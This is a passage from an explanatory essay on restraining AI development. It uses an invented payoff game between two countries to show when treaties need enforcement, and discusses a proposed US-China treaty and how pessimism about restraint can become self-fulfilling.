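| Only we do | −1 | 7 |
| Only they do | −10 | −10 |
| Both countries | −6 | −2 |

At a 50% risk, each country does best by doing what the other does, as in the race between two developers who hardly mind losing. Holding back is the better choice for a country only if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the other will build, so inspections alone could be enough for both to hold back.

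At a 10% risk, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get −2, when they could have gotten 0 by both holding back. A treaty now has to deter cheating as well as detect it. If inspectors shut down the secret projects they find but impose no other penalty, they would have to catch more than 87.5% of them. If sanctions also reduced a cheat's payoff by 8, catching about 44% would be enough. The payoffs are invented, but the example shows why a treaty needs stronger enforcement when leaders think the risk is 10% than when they think it is 50%.

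Under the draft treaty, China and the United States would govern the agreement together, and each could check the other with its own intelligence services. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, required the Soviet Union to trust the United States while the United States kept its lead. Other countries might still object that China and the United States were locking in their joint advantage. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, and that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think that it could work technically if countries adopted it now, but that the political will doesn't yet exist.

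### When pessimism makes itself true

Some people object that predicting the failure of restraint helps to cause it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who argue that even if technology doesn't drive history, influential people's belief that it does has consequences. Elon Musk seems to be an example. Scher and colleagues report that Musk has indicated he joined the AI race because it would happen anyway. If several company heads think this way, each one's decision to join gives the others a reason to do the same.

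Pessimism can also stop people from preparing. Grace recalls that people worried about AI spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence while dismissing the idea of slowing anyone down as hopelessly ambitious. Both projects were very difficult, but they seriously attempted only the technical one. If few people draft laws or work out how to inspect data centres, a government that suddenly wants restraint will have few proposals or inspection methods ready to use.

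In one of Maas's examples, people in England didn't pursue mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them. Expectations about what others will permit can therefore affect investment even when no real obstacle exists.

In Grace's game, this objection is stronger at a 50% risk than at a 10% risk. At 50%, distrust alone can start a race, so pessimism can be self-fulfilling. At 10%, each country would build even if it were sure the other would hold back, and a country that held back without a treaty would probably lose. Someone who expects a race under these conditions may be right about the incentives.

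Pessimists about restraint could also turn out to be right if governments wait too long. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agree that they should. Smaller countries are acquiring more AI chips, which makes the chips harder to monitor, and companies are racing to automate AI research. Governments could start tracking chips now without deciding whether to ban anything. People who doubt that restraint will work can still pursue it alongside technical research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports serious effort on both, partly because learning how to make AI safe is still worthwhile if political efforts fail.
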